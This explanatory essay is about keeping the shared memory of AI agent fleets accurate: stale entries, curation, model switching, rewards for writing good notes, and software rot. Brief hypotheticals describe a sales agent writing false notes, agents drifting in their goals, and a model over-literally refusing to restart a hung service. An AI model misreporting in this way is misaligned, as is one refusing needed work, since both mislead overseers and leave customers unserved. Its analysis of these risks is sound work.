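| The world changes | Written rules fall behind | Written rules fall behind, and the agents cause some of the changes |
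| Records contradict one another | Readers seldom know which is newer | Software can compare dates, but agents also restate old errors under new dates |
| Nobody gets rewarded for upkeep | New work earns more credit | An operator can assign agents to upkeep and score them on it |

### Turnover without resignations

Each session starts with a fresh context, so a fleet in effect replaces its whole workforce every few hours. It can tolerate this for the same reason the car plant could add a second shift of newcomers without going back to 70 defects per car, which is that what the earlier workers learned was already in something the new ones could use.

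However, only what somebody writes down survives. Suppose an agent spends six hours tracing a fault in the billing service, learns which warnings mean nothing and which log runs a minute behind the others, and then saves two lines about the fault. A human engineer would have remembered the rest for years, but the agent loses it that evening. The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* argues that some patterns and intuitions very important to paid work are very hard to put into text, and that getting human experts to state them can be just as hard.

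The raw record partly makes up for this, because another agent can reread all six hours, which nobody can do with a retired engineer's career. A developer could also train the next model on such logs, passing on habits that no agent put into words. But one company's logs are usually too little training data to teach a model new facts reliably.

Switching models is a bigger disruption. All the agents change on the same day while the notes stay the same, and the new model may read them differently. Suppose the old model tended not to wait for migrate.sh to finish, so a curator rewrote the entry as "NEVER restart the billing service while migrate.sh is running." A new model that takes instructions more literally might refuse to restart the service even when the script has hung and customers can't pay.

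Some evidence supports this worry. In Liu's experiment, a store full of long answers shifted the output of an older DeepSeek model but had no measurable effect on a newer one. Yet notes can also help a model that didn't write them. Zhang and colleagues found that a memory written by GPT-5.4 more than doubled the wins of an agent running on a mid-sized Qwen model. Plainly worded procedures probably carry over well, but warnings aimed at one model's bad habits probably don't. Before switching models, an operator can run the new one on a few hundred old tasks with and without the notes, which no firm can do with new recruits.

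### Who has a reason to do the upkeep?

Firms neglect the upkeep of shared knowledge mainly because employees get credit for other work. Cheap AI labour doesn't change that, because agents scored on their own tasks get no credit for upkeep either.

One proposal is to train models on the quality of the notes they leave. After a model finishes a training task, it writes its notes, and fresh copies of it attempt further tasks with those notes in their context. The reward for the whole sequence is

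R = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)/n − λm,

where S₁ to Sₙ are the scores on the tasks, m is the length of the notes in tokens and λ is a small penalty per token. Training on this reward improves both the writing and the reading of notes, since a good score requires both.

The mix of later tasks determines what notes the model learns to write. Suppose 89% of them resemble the original task, 10% are unrelated and 1% repeat it exactly. A short tip that raises success from 60% to 70% on similar and repeated tasks adds 9 points to the average. A full solution to the original task might raise success to 100% on repeats but only to 62% on similar tasks, which adds about 2 points, and its greater length counts against it. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Running many tasks in sequence would also reward a model for correcting or deleting notes it inherited.

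This loop is an untested sketch. It does little about stale entries, because if the simulated company never changes, the best policy is to trust whatever the last copy wrote. A trainer would have to change the company partway through, for instance by making migrate.sh necessary for the first twenty deployments and the cause of failure in the twenty-first. Every task also needs a reliable score, which is easier to arrange in training than in a working company. The length penalty may also push models toward notes too compressed for people to read, which would make the store harder to audit. The closest thing to a test is *SkillForge*, which found modest gains from training a model alongside its skill library.

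Training copies to write for copies also assumes that the whole fleet runs on one model and works toward the same ends, but many fleets don't. The AI Village mixes agents from several developers. If a manufacturer shares a memory store with its suppliers, none of them will want to record the lowest price it would accept. Goals can also conflict inside a single company. A sales agent scored on closed deals may write that a customer is happy with the new price, whether or not that is true, and a support agent will read it as a fact.

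A fleet that starts with the same goals may not keep them. According to *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, agents with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, which may shift the goals and values they act on. If the billing agents and the payroll agents read different stores for a year, they may end up with somewhat different goals. The argument for solvability would then be partly circular, because it relies on shared goals to explain why the shared store will be well kept, while those goals depend partly on the store being well kept.

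Shared goals may matter less than they seem to, however. The programmers who keep Linux drivers up to date work for many employers, some of them competitors, and each looks after a part they need themselves. A mixed fleet could divide its store the same way, with each team responsible for the entries its own work depends on. Entries that everyone uses a little would still have no natural owner.

### More curators, more change

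The fleet of 1,000 agents described earlier could keep 720,000 entries in good order by spending a tenth of its time on checks, if each entry needed one every 30 days. How that number grows with the fleet depends on who causes the changes. Let s be the share of changes that the original fleet causes itself, and x the size of the fleet relative to 1,000 agents. If the agents' own changes increase in proportion to their number, then the fleet can sustain

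720,000 × x / (1 − s + sx)

entries.

| Share of changes the original fleet causes | 2,000 agents | 10,000 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 million | 7.2 million | none |
| 10% | 1.31 million | 3.8 million | 7.2 million |
| 50% | 960,000 | 1.31 million | 1.44 million |
| 100% | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |

Any share s above zero produces a ceiling of 720,000/s. For a fleet that runs a call centre, the share might be tiny and the ceiling irrelevant, but a fleet that writes most of a company's software could be near the bottom of the table.

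The formula treats all changes alike, but a fleet's own changes should be much easier to handle than changes from outside. When engineers at the billing company rebuilt the deployment system, none of them thought of the agents' notes. An agent doing the same job can also search the store for entries that mention deployment, and the operator can refuse to accept the rebuild until it has done so. If this saved nine tenths of the checking that the fleet's own changes would otherwise require, every ceiling in the table would be ten times as high.

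How much it saves depends on whether the agent can find the affected entries, which is the hard part of STALE's spreading conflicts. CUPMem, which looks for affected entries whenever something new arrives, did far better on these conflicts than systems that wait for a question. TRACE, which checks a returning agent's notes, was about as accurate when more teammates were active, which suggests that a crowded fleet is no harder to follow. But its accuracy fell sharply after longer absences. More happens in a faster fleet during an absence of the same length, so a day away might lower accuracy as much as a week does in a slower fleet.

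### Can a better model repair an old store?

New models arrive every few months, and each could start by cleaning up its predecessor's notes. Suppose an agent has a million-token context and reserves half of it for notes that it always sees. If it writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task and does ten tasks a day, the space is full after 50 days. By then a better model may be available that can condense the notes, or that doesn't need some of them because its training already covered their content.

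If each new model halves the length of the notes, it makes room for 25 more days of notes at the same rate. The oldest notes are halved each time, so a 1,000-token lesson shrinks to about 60 tokens after four generations. For a single agent, a larger context would ease the pressure, and so would moving detail into documents on disk and keeping only pointers in the context. A thousand agents pooling notes at this rate would fill the reserved space in a little over an hour, so they have to search a store instead, and the new model inherits the whole store.

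Zhang and colleagues' results are discouraging about repeated rewriting. All four frontier models that managed their own memory finished below their best scores, so greater capability shifted the peak but did not prevent the decline. In their tests of published memory systems, however, the stronger of two models declined less on average. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but if it continues, a model in 2028 might rewrite a memory store every week with very little damage.

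In these experiments, each model maintained a store it had written itself. The premise concerns a stronger model repairing a weaker one's store, which is easier in some ways. A strong model reading an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp would probably suspect that it doesn't always apply. But it couldn't tell from the entry which kind of task needs the lamp, so it would have to find that out from the raw record or a new test.

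So the premise is sound for an operator that keeps the logs and much weaker for one that keeps only the distilled lessons. Operators are tempted to delete logs once the lessons are written, because logs take up space and may contain customers' private information. That is also when it is hardest to see how useful the logs would be to a later model.

### A curator with the same blind spots

All four premises share a weakness. If the curator runs on the same model as the agents that wrote the entries, it will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if an agent misreads an error log and blames a crash on lack of memory, the curator may misread the log in the same way.

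Adding curators that are copies of the same model doesn't fix this. Suppose 10% of new entries are mistaken, and each curator misses one mistake in ten, independently of the writer and the other curators. Then 1% of entries are still wrong after one pass and 0.1% after two. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that every copy of the model shares. One pass leaves 5.5% of entries wrong, a second leaves 5.05%, and further passes never bring the share below 5%. If the second curator is instead a different model that shares only a tenth of the first one's blind spots, about 1% of entries are still wrong after two passes.

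Tests of language models as judges fit this pattern but don't isolate it. In Xiong, Lin and colleagues' study, agents did worse when a model decided which past results to store than when software checked the results against an answer key. A weak judge would produce the same gap even if it shared no blind spots with the agents.

Defenders of curation reply that a curator can test an entry instead of relying on its own opinion. If an entry blames a crash on lack of memory, the curator can give the service more memory and run the deployment again. If the service still crashes, that is evidence against the entry, even if every copy of the model finds it convincing.

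An operator can also test an entry by removing it. Zhang and colleagues did this to show that the frame entry was making GPT-5.4 fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve. A curator that reruns a sample of tasks with and without a suspect entry can find such cases even if it is no smarter than the writer.

Raw records help less than they seem to, because a log contains only what the agent looked at. If a blind spot kept the agent from opening the deployment configuration, a curator can't find the missing condition by rereading the log. The order of reading may also matter. GPT-5.4 wrote better lessons when it couldn't see its earlier ones, so a curator would probably do well to form its own view of a log before reading the entry someone else drew from it.

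The reply works wherever tests give quick, definite results, as they do for code, database scripts and puzzles with known solutions. But testing whether the discount hurts customer retention could take months and lose customers, so the operator has to rely on a second model or a person, either of which will at least make different mistakes.

### One memory or many layers?

If errors spread through what agents have in common, it matters how much they share. Readers of AI 2027 have argued about this. The scenario, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, is a fictional account of how AI development might go, centered on an invented company called OpenBrain. By the time of OpenBrain's system Agent-4, the copies remember and are connected to one another, so they are in effect one continuous AI.

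Critics of this part of the scenario expect AIs to stay separate. An AI that changes every week is hard to build on, because it may have lost the programming ability that a customer tested last week. Learning one thing also tends to make a model worse at another. Shared memory stores have a similar problem, because a new entry can push an old one out of the few that a search returns, so agents improve at one task and get worse at another. These critics think companies will prefer AIs that they can restart from a known state, perhaps with separate layers of skills for separate jobs. They also said at first that no company was working on anything like a common memory, but GitHub, Anthropic and others now sell shared stores.

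The defenders respond to the other objections that a company can save each state of a memory, as programmers save each version of their code, and return to an earlier one when something breaks. They also argue that memory is too useful to forgo, since people fail less often at a task the longer they work on it, while an AI without memory fails at a constant rate. Competition, they say, would lead companies to use memory despite doubts about reliability. In their view, a company would still run copies without memories for some purposes, but at least one huge group of agents would learn continuously as a unit and do the core research.

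People who take a middle position expect agents to share a large base of memories, built up during training and from less sensitive work, while projects, teams and roles also have their own stores. The copies would exchange what they had learned every few weeks at first, and more often as AI took over more of the research. People who hold this view accept that an operator might keep older versions with different memories, or vary the agents on purpose, for safety.

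Some people think intelligence stays effective only when something outside it does the selecting, as markets do by removing badly run firms. They expect a merged memory to do worse in the long run because it leaves no alternatives to select from. Others think a capable enough mind needs no outside selection, and they expect strong pressure to merge. A further reply is that the question is beside the point, since natural selection produced human beings and each of them still has a single self with a long memory. But there are billions of people, each with a separate memory, so the comparison supports many agents with one memory each at least as well as one memory for all.

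In March's model, fast socialization made employees give up their own correct beliefs before the organizational code had learned from them. Frequent syncing does the same to agents. Suppose the payroll team's store says to run migrate.sh and the billing team's store says not to. A curator who sees the difference knows there is something to look into. If software had merged the two stores overnight and kept the majority view, the curator would see nothing odd. Somebody still has to compare separate stores, because a bad habit can persist locally, as Rendell and colleagues found in their simulated neighbourhoods.

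A fleet can also keep some diversity without giving up the common store. Suppose 50 agents in a fleet of 1,000 work without the store, each doing ten tasks a day. If stale entries had lowered the other 950 agents' success rate to 85% while the 50 still managed 90%, about 350 tasks from the small group, less than a day's work, would normally be enough to reveal the difference. The 50 do the job of Rogers' experimenters, and the operator can maintain them because it sets their number directly instead of leaving it to natural selection. The comparison wouldn't identify the faulty entries, but the operator would know when to start looking for them.

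### Does everything that adapts rot?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a more general reason to doubt that a fleet could keep its knowledge fresh forever. In *More than death, fear decay*, he notes that someone with enough money can keep a car or a building in nearly original condition by replacing whatever wears out. But firms, legal systems and large programs adapt by changing their own design. These changes add connections between the parts, and they seldom come in pieces that can be replaced later. Hanson thinks such systems therefore become harder to adapt as they go on adapting, and that nobody knows how to stop this at a reasonable cost. The exceptions are mostly systems that are small and simple, have stable surroundings, or get enormous amounts of redesign.

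Hanson finds one clear exception in biology, which is life as a whole. If every species lost some ability to adapt each time it changed, life would have become steadily worse at adapting and eventually died out. Specialist species do seem to go extinct more easily, but generalists have kept adapting over very long periods. Hanson doubts that a cure requiring little sacrifice ever evolved, since it would presumably have evolved in individual animals too, and they still age. He thinks it more likely that the surviving species have sacrificed a lot all along to stay adaptable, and that others did not, thrived for a while and then disappeared. He therefore distrusts predictions that a single AI mind will go on improving itself forever.

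The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected in 2015 that old software often becomes more flexible with age. Programmers have kept patching the web server Apache, whose name is a pun on "a patched server." Linux began as a way to run Unix on one kind of personal computer and now runs Android phones and much of the internet. Lemire thinks that when companies replace an old database, the reason isn't that it got worse.

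In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson explains software rot by distinguishing a system's content, which people can add or change without touching the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. Linux could grow because its core design suited a stable problem, so nearly all the growth was content. This agrees with Godfrey and Tu's finding that device drivers made up more than half of the code. When conditions require a different core, the content fitted to the old one gets in the way, and people usually have to start again.

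This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any system that lasts can be counted as one whose architecture happened to suit the problem. Hanson also says he knows of no data on whether cities, nations or languages age. Another objection is that much of what people call rot is abandonment. A program can stay in good condition for decades while somebody pays for its maintenance and deteriorate after the payments stop, which looks just like wearing out to an outside observer.

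Most of a shared store is content in Hanson's sense. An agent can replace the entry about migrate.sh without touching the entry about log times. The architecture includes the categories that entries fall into, the skills that call other skills, and the programs agents have built around the store. CUPMem's fixed list of areas of life is a small example, because changing it would mean sorting every entry again. A fleet that left its architecture unchanged for years would probably end up where Hanson expects.

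It therefore matters whether a fleet can start again more easily than a company can. Hanson thinks total rewrites of software often fail because the live system keeps changing while the replacement is being built, according to *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, software firm Scalable Path's write-up of an interview with him. The interview itself, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), also discusses whether languages and corporations rot as software does.

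That problem depends mainly on speed. Suppose a system contains ten years' worth of features and a team copies them five times as fast as other people add new ones. After two years the team has copied the original features, but the live system has gained two more years' worth. The copy catches up after two and a half years. If the team copies features only as fast as others add them, it never catches up.

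A fleet has an advantage over a company because it can put a thousand agents on a rebuild. The advantage is largest when the store is mostly content and the agents can rebuild it from raw records in separate pieces. A fleet of 1,000 agents that each finish ten tasks a day produces about 3.65 million logs in a year. At 100 logs per job, the limit for one of Anthropic's dreams, rereading them takes 36,500 jobs, which can run side by side. Someone then has to consolidate the 36,500 partial stores into one, which brings back all the problems Zhang and colleagues found. So a fleet can bear the continuing burden that Hanson attributes to generalist species more easily than a company can, but his argument gives no reason to think the fleet could ever shed it.

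### Hard, or neglected?

People have been building shared stores for only a few years, so present failures may reflect where the effort has gone more than how difficult the problem is. *Always-On Agents* offers some evidence for this in its survey of 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, which it sorts by the stage of memory they address. In its account, an agent observes, writes, validates, organizes, retrieves and acts, and later updates, forgets, audits and rolls back, which means undoing a change and whatever followed from it. Research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving, and the survey calls validation "the missing gate" and rollback "the rarest capability."

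An agent that forgets everything between tasks never faces most of these duties. It has no old permissions to misuse and no summaries that still contain deleted facts. These problems arise only when memory persists, which is a plausible reason why research on them is young. Most tests score an agent's answers, which may also have held the research back, since a store can score well with no record of where an entry came from or what else depends on it. The survey proposes a test that scores how a system changes and repairs its records, but so far this is a pilot.

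The imbalance is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. The survey describes its collection as a scoped map, not a census, and it deliberately includes some borderline work on long contexts and document search, which is bound to be about retrieval. A count of papers also can't distinguish a topic researchers overlooked from one they tried and abandoned, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

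The results of actual attempts are a better guide. If neglect were the main problem, early attempts should bring large gains. Several have, including CUPMem's search for affected entries, MemStrata's comparison of the parts of each fact, and simply allowing entries to be deleted in Zhang and colleagues' tests. These methods are all simple, and some resemble common database techniques.

The gains shrink when a system has to interpret information instead of looking it up. MemStrata missed more than half of the changes in messier text, and CUPMem did much worse on everyday requests than on direct questions. Consolidation is among the more heavily studied operations, so a lack of research is a poor explanation for why all seven published systems that Zhang and colleagues examined got worse as they kept rewriting their memories.

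Undoing an error after it has spread probably belongs somewhere between these. Databases can reverse a transaction because they log each change as it happens. A model that condenses fifty entries into one paragraph keeps no such log, and the survey lists deletion of every derived copy among the rules that a system with lasting memory should satisfy. Li and colleagues found that agents may ignore an instruction to record the entries they rely on, but an operator could have the software log each entry as an agent opens it, which is routine engineering. Deciding which of the opened entries had influenced the claim would still take judgment.
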